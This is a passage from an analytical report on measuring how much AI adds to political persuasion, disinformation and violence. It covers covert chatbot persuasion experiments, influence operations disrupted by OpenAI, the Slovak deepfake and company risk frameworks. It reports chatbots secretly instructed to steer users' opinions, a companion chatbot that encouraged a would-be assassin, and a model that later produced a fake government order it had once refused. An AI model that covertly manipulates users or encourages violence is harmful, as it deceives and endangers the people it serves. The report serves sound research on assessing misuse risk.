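Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing the assigned side, and an ordinary chatbot occasionally argued that side by chance. Among people who completed the final survey, instructing the chatbot to argue a side raised the share who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Adjusting for this gave an effect of 0.068 per person who encountered the argument, with an interval from 0 to 0.136.

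| | Effect (standard deviations) | Overt effect divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert arm | 0.034 | 10.6 |
| Per person who saw a mention | 0.057 | 6.3 |
| Per person who met the intended argument | 0.068 | 5.3 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 1 |

Reaching everybody would have roughly doubled the effect at most. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the tenfold gap, leaving a five- or sixfold difference.

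One likely reason is that each covert argument was shorter. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. But people who saw any covert mention of basic income saw it in between three and four conversations on average, so they probably read about 200 words in total. Scattered remarks seem to persuade less than the same number of words in one sustained argument, where the chatbot can answer objections and the user is thinking about the subject.

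Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the experiment to predict which participants would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views changed no more than the bottom third's did.

The overt conversation also had an advantage in timing, because participants answered the questions straight afterwards, whereas some covert remarks were weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make such a remark in the day before the survey, the estimated effect per person it tried to persuade was 0.14, still only two-fifths of the overt effect. These people were not a random group, so the figure is only a rough guide.

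Secrecy does not seem to be the main obstacle, because a covert instruction can work reasonably well when people talk about the subject. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the rest, it was instructed to be balanced. The hidden advocacy moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later.

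#### What the experiment implies for a real company

A company with different aims might get larger or smaller effects. They might be smaller because Velez and colleagues' payments encouraged heavy use, and more familiar issues would have given the model fewer chances to persuade. Only 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion, and opinions on both are harder to change. On the other hand, the instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

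A chatbot that tried harder to persuade users would be more likely to be found out. Users found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it less during the experiment.

The comparison also doesn't quite measure uplift, because both groups had a chatbot. The 0.034 is the effect of adding a message to an existing tool, Y(1,1) − Y(0,1). A company without a chatbot could buy advertisements instead, and Velez and colleagues consider the covert effect comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on candidate ratings. But a company whose chatbot already has millions of users can add an instruction almost for free.

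### What persuasion experiments leave out

#### Action

Most of these experiments measured opinions, which may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Of eight persuasion strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

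The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions. The combinations that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result more firmly supports the caution that a model's lead in changing opinions may not carry over to action. These experiments had no arm in which humans did the persuading, so they cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of using AI. The donation experiment did have one, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than missing an election or attacking someone.

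#### Violence

None of these experiments measured violence, and average opinions are a poor proxy for it. A model could leave the average participant's opinions unchanged and still help the one person in ten thousand who is looking for encouragement. An experiment that assigns strangers to separate conversations also cannot detect whether a tool helps hostile people find accomplices, as VK seems to have done.

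#### Spread between people

Persuasion experiments measure the effect only on the person who talks to the chatbot. The total effect could be larger than the estimate if that person goes on to persuade relatives, or smaller if those relatives talk them out of it. In Rwanda, most of the radio station RTLM's estimated effect on militia violence came through spillovers between neighbouring villages. Researchers could test for spillovers from chatbots by randomising whole towns or groups of friends and surveying people who never used the chatbot.

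#### Competing messages

Participants in these experiments usually hear from only one side, whereas voters hear from several. If two rival campaigns adopt equally persuasive chatbots, the effects could be large but cancel out, leaving the election result unchanged. An experiment that varies access to only one side's chatbot would miss this. It would also need an arm in which people talk to both sides' chatbots and another in which both sides use human persuaders. Competition offers less protection when one side's supporters are sent a false polling place, since the other side has no reason to correct it.

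#### Receptive targets

Velez and colleagues instructed their chatbot to argue against what each person already believed. That design makes sense for studying whether AI can change votes, but a campaign that wants people to act would start with those who already agree. In the petition experiments, chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

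The AI's lead over human persuaders may be smaller among people who already agree. In the British contests with debaters and other human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI led by 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and by 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement, perhaps because the second group had less room to move. To measure uplift in mobilisation, a study would have to recruit sympathisers, give some of them a human organiser and others a chatbot, and count how many in each group act. None of these experiments did that for a political action.

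## What observed campaigns and elections can show

Real campaigns and elections include much that persuasion experiments leave out, such as rival messages, voters who ignore most of what reaches them and, occasionally, violence. But they rarely have a comparison group, and most records of them cover only one step in the process that runs from producing a message to people acting on it.

### Spending on AI-made advertisements

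*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending on these advertisements in the US midterm elections was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. The 2024 figure would therefore be only about $60,000, which is so low that part of the increase may come from researchers looking harder for such advertisements.

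Finding AI-generated advertisements is partly guesswork. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff watch for artificial-looking images. The project had found 33 advertisements by May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the project's October count of 220. All these figures are minimums, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and 69% of the advertisements on the September list had none. The method works best for advertisements that look artificial or have already caused controversy, so it is most likely to miss fakes good enough to fool people.

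Spending is a rough measure of reach. At five cents a view, the YouTube price in Chen and colleagues' cost estimates, $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion views. It would buy the same number of views for conventionally filmed advertisements, and the campaigns would presumably have spent most of the money on those if they had not had AI. AI makes an advertisement cheaper to produce and may make it more or less persuasive, but the spending total doesn't measure either effect.

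#### Why the election result does not measure the effect

Democrats won the midterms. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI after "bruising losses". James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race. These losses alone don't show that AI-generated ads failed to sway voters. The invented figures below show three ways a Republican candidate could have run AI-made ads and lost with 47% of the vote.

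| Effect of using AI | Vote with conventional advertisements | Vote with AI-made advertisements | Uplift in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helped | 46% | 47% | +1 point |
| It made no difference | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| It backfired | 48% | 47% | −1 point |

The candidate loses in every row, and only the third column is observable. A Republican win would have been equally uninformative.

Comparing candidates who used AI with candidates who didn't would not help much either. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Republicans were "going all in" on AI advertisements while Democrats shunned them and presented them as a sign of dishonesty. The two groups therefore differed in party, which affects votes far more than any advertisement does. Even within one party, the comparison would be skewed because campaigns spend most where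 they expect a close race.

A better study would compare neighbouring counties in different television markets, where one market happened to carry AI-made advertisements for a candidate and the other carried conventional ones for the same candidate. This is close to the signal-coverage design. The researcher would still have to separate votes won by deception from votes won by ordinary persuasion, because only deception is political harm. A missing disclaimer doesn't prove that an advertisement was deceptive, since it can use AI just for a harmless background.

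### Voters who asked a chatbot

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The survey measures whether people used a chatbot, not what answers they got or what they did with them. It may also miss people who read an AI summary above their search results and didn't think of it as a chatbot.

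Bode and Groome also describe research on what people ask chatbots and how accurate the answers are. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most asked for facts, such as the date of an election, and far fewer asked for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots and AI search summaries on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Most were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, though accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

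Multiplying these figures gives only a hypothetical estimate. Eight per cent of American adults is about 21 million people. If each had asked one question about how to vote, and 5% to 8% of the answers were wrong, between 1 million and 1.7 million people would have received a wrong answer.

That would be a poor estimate of harm, because many of the 21 million probably asked about candidates instead, and many errors would not stop anyone from voting. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of Claude wrongly stating that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. People who did get a wrong polling place could have noticed the mistake in time. Neither the survey nor the accuracy tests measured how often these people would have been misled by the source they would otherwise have used.

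Ahmed's own tests for the Brennan Center, a policy institute, measure what a propagandist could produce, rather than what anyone has produced or distributed. Every image, audio or video tool the team tried produced convincing false content about elections, and in October 2026 one model made a fake government order that it had refused to make in April.

### Threat reports from AI companies

Unlike outside researchers, AI companies can see what propagandists ask their models to do. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert campaigns that used its models. These reports are the best public record of how such campaigns use generative AI, and most describe campaigns with hardly any audience.

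The pattern was the same before OpenAI's reports began. About a year after ChatGPT's release, a Russian group known as Doppelganger set up a fake American news site whose articles were probably AI-written. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future told reporters that posts promoting the group's articles got "a handful or so of views", according to CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*. The same article mentions a more worrying finding by Microsoft that Chinese propagandists' AI-made images drew more engagement from real users. More engagement per item increases reach, but that is still a long way from causing harm.

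#### How investigators grade reach

OpenAI grades most operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. The grade depends on how far an operation's material has spread.

| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
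| 3 | It spreads through several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

None of the first five operations that OpenAI disclosed, in May 2024, rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* that an operation commenting on both sides of the 2024 presidential race was at the low end of Category 2, and that most of its posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI (2025) put another Iranian operation, which posed as Latinos on X, in Category 1 and found that its typical posts had 150 to 350 views and no likes. In 2026 OpenAI also gave a Category 1 rating to a Chinese operation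 that had spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data.

The scale measures distribution and is most useful for deciding which operations need a quick response. It is less useful for estimating harm, because its categories are ranks that can't be meaningfully added or averaged. A story that a politician repeats to an uninterested audience is in Category 5, while one that misdirects 5,000 voters within a single online community could stay in Category 1. The yacht story on DCWeekly would reach Category 5 because Vance repeated it. Its grade would be the same whether the site had copied its articles or generated them with AI, so a high grade is not evidence of uplift.

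#### The October 2026 report

In 2024, Nimmo told reporters that AI helped propagandists produce more content and translate it but did not solve their main problem, distribution. None of the operations OpenAI had closed by then relied on AI content alone; he said they mixed it with human work (Michigan Public, 2024).

The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, had found better ways to distribute their material. The Iranian one reached the audiences of real publications by pitching articles to their editors. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, who had helped to expose DCWeekly, as saying that the copy "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. If Linvill is right, better writing helped with distribution after all, because editors had to accept the articles before readers could see them.

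AI could plausibly add reach this way, but how much it adds depends on what the operators could have done without it. A fluent freelance editor could have polished a hundred articles and their pitches over fifteen months. To estimate the uplift, an analyst would want to know how many pitches the outlets rejected, and how many they had accepted from the same people before ChatGPT. The operators' internal reports might contain these figures.

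The Russian operation used a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk reports that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know who was behind it, and that much of what it published seemed to be their own research. That work would have existed without AI. The operation used ChatGPT to produce forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to deny them. A denial shows that somebody took a claim seriously, but it is a poor measure of how many people believed it, since officials may deny a rumour that few people have heard.

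#### Which operations get caught

OpenAI can report only operations that use its models and that it detects. Propagandists who run a free model on their own computers never appear in its records. Suppose 100 operations exist, and 10 of them reach a large audience. If operators who are good at winning an audience are also good at hiding, the company might catch half of the 90 small operations but only one of the 10 large ones. Its reports would cover 46 operations, and about 2% of those would have a large audience, compared with 10% of all operations.

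The bias can also go the other way, because large operations attract attention from journalists and social media companies, who pass on tips. If the company caught 9 of the 10 large operations and 18 of the small ones, a third of its reports would concern large ones. Nobody outside the companies knows which bias is stronger, so an average over published cases is not an estimate for all operations.

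An operation that loses its accounts in the first month has had little time to build an audience, so its low grade may partly reflect how fast the company acted. The cases are also not independent. The February 2025 accounts in OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) were linked to two operations the company had already disrupted in 2024. One of them, STORM-2035, was also behind the posts by supposed Latinos. Counting each report as a new operation would therefore overstate how many there are. The returns also suggest that closing accounts interrupts an operation but does not end it.

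Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they failed to catch, and it could also be used to estimate how many operations go undetected. Suppose OpenAI lists 40 operations and a social media company independently lists 30, with 12 on both lists. OpenAI has then found 12 of the other company's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all operations, the total is 40 / 0.4, or 100. If the companies share tips, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate would also miss operations that neither company could detect.

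The reports provide better evidence about how operators produce campaigns than about what effects the campaigns have. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to social media automatically, to sort usernames and links, and to draft reports for their superiors. A count of AI-written posts would not measure the time saved on these tasks.

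An AI company could learn more from its own bans. It knows when it closed an operation's accounts, and a social media company can count the operation's posts before and after. The comparison would work like the one for outages, except that a ban affects only one operation and lasts until the operators find another account or model.

### Interviews with makers and defenders

Threat reports don't show why people choose AI or what holds them back. In the 55 interviews mentioned earlier, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people about this. The 35 in Taiwan, interviewed around the January 2024 election, were mostly fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who try to counter propaganda. The 37 in India, interviewed just after that country's election the same year, also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who made content themselves.

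Defenders in both places had expected mainly deceptive fakes of candidates and events, but they saw relatively few. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter in India, said that people were using the technology for voter outreach and political memes. Daepp and colleagues sorted the uses they heard about by whether the AI was obvious or hidden and whether the content was positive or negative about its subject. Many of the items that people called deepfakes promoted a candidate, often with a label or a cartoonish style that made the use of AI plain. In practice, AI helped people work across languages and formats and avoid detection.

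These interviews provide information about the production link and the reasons behind it, which the other records mostly lack. They are also relevant to a disagreement about why deepfakes have been rarer than people feared. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that fakes were already cheap to make without AI, and Simon and Altay stress how hard it is to win attention. Daepp and colleagues give more weight to social restraints, such as the law and the damage to a creator's reputation if the fake is exposed.

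Estimates of uplift depend on whether limited attention or restraint explains the shortage of deceptive fakes. Limited attention affects everyone, but fear of the consequences restrains a consultant in Delhi with a business to protect more than it restrains a foreign intelligence service. If restraint is the explanation, AI could still give foreign operators a large uplift, and restraint could weaken at home if creators stopped fearing the consequences. Daepp and colleagues therefore worry most about foreign campaigns that use AI to spread a narrative in many languages and wordings.

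The sample has obvious gaps. The researchers found many participants through other participants, and paid those in India between $100 and $400. A consultant who had secretly faked a rival's voice would have had good reason to decline an interview or keep quiet about the fake, so deception may be more common than the interviews suggest. The researchers interviewed no one in Taiwan as a creator. The fieldwork ended in June 2024, when convincing video was harder to make than it is now.

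### Tracing a single case

Daepp and colleagues mention a few exceptions in which fraudulent deepfakes were thought to have had an impact. The best-known possible case is from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to a journalist about rigging the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. The recording was harder to rebut because Slovak media observe a period of silence just before an election. Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18.0% to 22.9%.

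The gap between the polls and the result cannot be used to estimate the recording's effect, though some commentators inferred that the recording had swung the election because polls had shown a close race. Exit polls, which ask people how they have just voted, also put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and those voters had already had two days to hear the recording. So the polls were wrong for some other reason.

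Political scientists study single cases by process tracing. They list the steps through which a cause would have produced an outcome and look for evidence of each. If one step did not happen, that explanation fails, even if the evidence for the other steps is strong.

| Step | Evidence that would help to establish it |
|---|---|
| Voters heard the recording before they voted | Records of plays in Slovakia, by date |
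| Some of them believed it | Surveys of listeners and of similar people who had not heard it |
| Some changed their vote or stayed at home | The same people's intentions before and after hearing it |
| Without AI, the same people would have misled fewer voters | Tests of the recording against an actor's imitation and a written transcript |

The first three steps would establish that the recording did political harm, because votes changed by deception count as harm even if the winner stays the same. The recording would have changed which party came first only if it had taken about 148,000 votes from Progressive Slovakia, or half as many if all of those votes went to Smer. Even if it did, Fico might have formed the government without it, since that depended on which other parties would join a coalition.

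Uplift depends on the fourth step. The forgers could have hired a mimic or published an invented transcript, and the story of a liberal politician plotting fraud would have appealed to the same people. Researchers could still test this step by presenting the different versions to people who have never heard of the case, then telling them the truth. This would measure belief rather than votes, but it would at least compare AI with an alternative.

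#### Attackers who used a chatbot

The same problem is worse for violence, because there are few cases and each has many causes. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, and its replies encouraged him when he described himself as an assassin. A court sentenced him to nine years. In January 2025, an American soldier killed himself and set off an explosion outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing, and he left notes with political grievances.

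Chatbots leave dated transcripts, which makes their influence easier to trace than that of radio broadcasts. An investigator can see whether the user or the chatbot first raised the idea of violence, whether the plan changed after an answer, and whether the user carried on after a refusal. Prosecutors said Chail had earlier tried to get a job that would bring him close to the royal family, which suggests that his plan was older than the conversations. The chatbot's encouragement could still have affected whether he went through with it.

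A transcript records only what happened with the tool. It doesn't show whether, without the chatbot, Chail would have found encouragement elsewhere or lost his nerve. Nor does it show how much longer the soldier would have needed without one, or whether the delay would have stopped him. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the soldier information already public on the internet, and he also had special forces training. Both points suggest that the uplift was small, but they don't show that there was none, because finding public information takes time.

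If 60% of people of an attacker's age use chatbots, we should expect about 60% of attackers to have used them even if chatbots have no effect on violence. Transcripts from attackers alone are also weak evidence of an effect, since other users may have had equally disturbing conversations and harmed nobody. An investigator would need to compare the attackers with those users, and with would-be attackers who had no chatbot.

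### What a missing effect means

No one has yet shown that generative AI changed the result of a national election. Whether that justifies concluding that it had no effect depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

Suppose researchers compare 100 counties where voters saw AI-made propaganda with 100 similar counties where they saw the conventional kind. After the researchers adjust for past results and demographics, the vote still varies between counties with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

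SE = 3 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.42 points

At the usual 5% significance level, the researchers will report an effect only if their estimate is at least 0.83 points (1.96 standard errors) from zero. Estimates vary by chance around the true effect, so the researchers will detect an effect with the following probabilities.

| True effect (points) | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.42 | 17% |
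| 0.83 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 94% |

Researchers conventionally want a power of at least 80%, so this study is suited only to detecting effects of about 1.2 points or more. DellaVigna and Kaplan found an effect of 0.42 points for Fox News in one of their main comparisons, and this study would miss an effect of that size five times out of six. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 800 counties in each group, which together would be roughly half the counties in the United States. The actual number would be higher, because neighbouring counties, like neighbouring villages in Rwanda, are not independent.

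An effect is even harder to detect when many voters in the exposed counties never saw the propaganda. If only a quarter of them saw it, a 2-point effect on those voters would average out to an intention-to-treat effect of 0.5 points across all voters in those counties, which this study would detect about one time in five.

The most informative part of a null result is its confidence interval. An estimate of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.42 gives a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.9. This interval is good evidence against an effect of 2 points but no evidence against one of half a point. In a state with 10 million voters, half a point is 50,000 votes, so researchers need to decide in advance how small an effect they care about. The same reading applies to Wack and colleagues' survey of DCWeekly's readers and to most estimates for state laws on AI.

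Low power also distorts positive results. If the true effect is 0.42 points, an estimated increase will be statistically significant only when chance pushes it to 0.83 points or more, about double the true effect. Many small studies of the same modest effect may therefore produce a lot of null results and a few large overestimates. Low power may partly explain the very large estimates for VK and for the German internet outages.

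An effect on political violence is even harder to detect because such violence is rare. Suppose a country averages 10 politically motivated attacks a year, varying at random, and generative AI raises the average to 12. An analyst who treats 16 or more attacks as a warning sign will raise a false alarm in about 5% of years without AI's effect. With it, the count will reach 16 in only about 16% of years, so the 20% increase would usually go unnoticed. Longer records would help only if nothing else affected the number of attacks.

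### Counting every AI-made item as harm

The opposite error is to treat the number of AI-made items as a measure of the damage. Daepp and colleagues point out that databases of political deepfakes mix malicious items with consensual, harmless and even positive ones, so a database can grow because more candidates are using AI to translate their own speeches. It would be the same mistake to measure damage by the $187 million spent on advertisements or by the combined followers of every outlet that ran a planted article.

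Suppose a database lists 500 AI-made items from an election with 5 million voters. Of these, 300 are memes and openly AI-made promotion that deceive nobody. Another 150 are deceptive, but their makers would have produced equally effective fakes without AI. The remaining 50 exist only because of AI. Hardly anyone sees 45 of them, and the other 5 each send 200 people to the wrong polling place, so the uplift is 1,000 misdirected voters.

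An analyst who counts items would report 500 cases of AI harm. Another who looks at the election result would report none, because 1,000 voters are 0.02% of the electorate, far too few for a comparison of counties to detect. Complaints to election officials and records of people who went to the wrong place would be better sources for harm on this scale. Officials could ask those voters where they got the address and trace the message to whoever made it.

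## What this means for assessing AI misuse risk

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before election officials could trace any misdirected voters to it, so the companies and the regulators who check their decisions rely on forecasts. Most of these forecasts are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already allows. This is close to uplift, but assessors disagree about what counts as existing technology, and many of their tests measure only how persuasive a model is.

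### Marginal risk in six steps

In early 2024, governments were working out how to regulate open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw such a model after release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the debate was so heated partly because each study examined a different part of the problem. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet. They proposed six steps for a complete analysis. The table matches these steps to the four worlds described earlier.

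| Step | What the analyst does | Counterpart in the four worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Names the actors, their resources and their method | Defines the campaign and its next-best means |
| 2. Existing risk | Estimates the harm without the model | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) |
| 3. Existing defences | Lists the filters, laws and habits that limit the harm | Reduce Y(1,0) and Y(1,1) |
| 4. Marginal risk | Looks for evidence of what the model adds | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) |
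| 5. New defences | Predicts how defenders will respond | Reduce Y(1,1) over time |
| 6. Uncertainty | States the assumptions | A range for every figure |

Existing defences can cancel out an increase in the production of harmful messages. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. A false message about a polling place does less harm if every voter has an official card with the right address.

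Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The disinformation analysis covered neither existing defences nor evidence of marginal risk. They judged the incomplete analyses insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders can use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because someone with no Photoshop skills can use a model that somebody else has adapted to depict a particular person.

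The second case is largely an entry effect, which the six steps don't cover separately. An analyst who lists only existing propagandists as the threat will miss it, so the list should also include people who have the motive but have so far lacked the means.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

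### How companies and regulators treat manipulation

#### OpenAI

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of the most serious risks from its models, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. To qualify for tracking, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A broadcast that contributed to a genocide would meet that standard, but a lie that changed the result of a national election would not, unless harm on that scale followed.

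An outcome is "net new" if nobody could have achieved it with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, with the same resources or for the same cost. One person running propaganda in thirty languages might well qualify. OpenAI left persuasion out because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and that decision doesn't show that AI adds little to persuasion.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This is a weaker reason, since a problem can need responses from both society and the company that sells the tool. OpenAI still addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version divided safety experts, and that some criticised the removal of persuasion.

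New laws led OpenAI to address manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company complies with a Californian law and a European code of practice, lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). The framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. It defines three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI does not yet estimate how likely or severe manipulation would be.

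OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, because a test before release cannot measure how many people a campaign will reach. However, OpenAI can monitor only its own users, and it has not said publicly how much manipulation would lead it to restrict a model.

#### The European code

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's definition of harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or powerful decision-makers. Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of this risk, although a rating such as "moderate" is enough. They must also define measurable tiers based on what a model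 can do, including at least one that the model has not reached.

What OpenAI has published meets neither requirement for manipulation. It is a public summary, so the full version may contain more.

The code's wording could also lead assessors to overlook the entry effect. Its definitions for weapons and cyberattacks mention lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, but its definition for manipulation mentions only better persuasion, deception and targeting. An assessor who followed that wording closely could be satisfied with a model no more persuasive than a human writer, even if the model allowed hundreds of new groups to run campaigns.

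#### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a manipulation threshold that the company calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it would likely cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google defines "additional" relative to a world without generative AI.

Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment that fits this definition fairly well. The researchers randomly assigned people to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. They measured behaviour as well as attitudes, and recorded how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it. Whether the result measures uplift depends on how good the material without AI was.

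### What the usual tests leave out

#### Ratings of persuasiveness

The easiest test is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it classed its o1 model as a medium risk for political persuasion. They object that ratings rarely correlate with changes of opinion, so the method could greatly overstate or understate a model's danger. The petitions on Change.org are evidence for this objection. Raters judged them far more persuasive after the AI tool arrived, but the petitions attracted no more support.

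Anthropic avoided this mistake by asking people their opinion before and after they read an argument. Chen and colleagues found other problems with Anthropic's study. People who read the human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once, and the analysis compared AI and human arguments across different claims instead of within each claim. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from differences in participants or topics.

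#### Simulated voters

A model can also try to persuade another model that plays a voter. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counted significant shifts in "human or model opinions" as successful persuasion. The lab tested 18 models and put most in a yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.

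Testing persuasion on simulated voters is cheap and avoids misleading real people. But simulated voters don't have to get to a polling place, don't talk to friends and have no reason to stop reading. Models trained to be agreeable may also be easier to persuade than people are. Such a test can rank models by persuasiveness only if the ranking holds for real people, which developers would have to check with human participants.

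The yellow zone does not measure uplift. Thirteen of the 18 models were open, so if most of the 18 were in the yellow zone, at least five open models were. Nobody can control the deployment of a model that people have already downloaded, and another model of the same ability might add very little to what they can do.

#### Scores that assume exposure

As Chen and colleagues point out, even good experiments with real people usually don't account for how many people a campaign would reach. If a new model's messages are 20% more persuasive than a human writer's but reach half as many people, the campaign persuades 40% fewer people.

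Developers can fairly respond that exposure depends on the propagandist and the platform, neither of which is present in a laboratory test. A score that assumes exposure isolates what the developer can change. It also allows a correct comparison between two tools whenever both would reach the same people, but it is a mistake to report it as an estimate of harm.

Developers also use simple tests to save time. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* that frequent releases require evaluations it can run at scale, with slower expert studies as a check. It also tries to test a model at its most capable, so that a propagandist won't later get more out of it than the company did. These are good reasons to use quick tests to decide which models need closer study, but a rating or a simulated conversation still doesn't show how a model would affect votes.

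### Which baseline?

Suppose a company releases ten models in succession, and each raises the harm from political campaigns by 10%. The increases multiply, so if campaigns misled 100 voters a year before the first release, they would mislead about 259 a year after the tenth (100 × 1.1^10). Yet no model would look alarming compared with its predecessor.

| Baseline for the tenth release | Added harm | Where current policies use a similar baseline |
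|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 159% | Google's definition of its threshold; OpenAI's "net new" test, which uses the tools of 2021 |
| The previous model | 10% | The European code's lighter duties for models similar to an accepted one |
| The best open model, three releases behind | 33% | The European code's exemption from its security rules; one factor in Google's release decisions |

All three percentages are correct, and each suits a different decision. A government that wants to know how much generative AI has added to political harm needs the comparison with no AI. A company deciding whether an update needs a new round of tests can compare it with the previous model. The best open model is the right baseline for deciding whether to withhold a model or add safeguards, because propagandists who can't use that model will use the open one instead.

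Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a gradual rise in risk unless someone also tracks the total increase. The European code partly guards against this, because a new model qualifies for lighter duties only if its test scores are no higher than a reference model's, apart from a negligible margin. But the code also lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise risk. A model that has passed a full assessment can become the reference for the next one, so many of these small increases could still add up to a material increase in risk. Keeping the same reference model for several years would prevent this.

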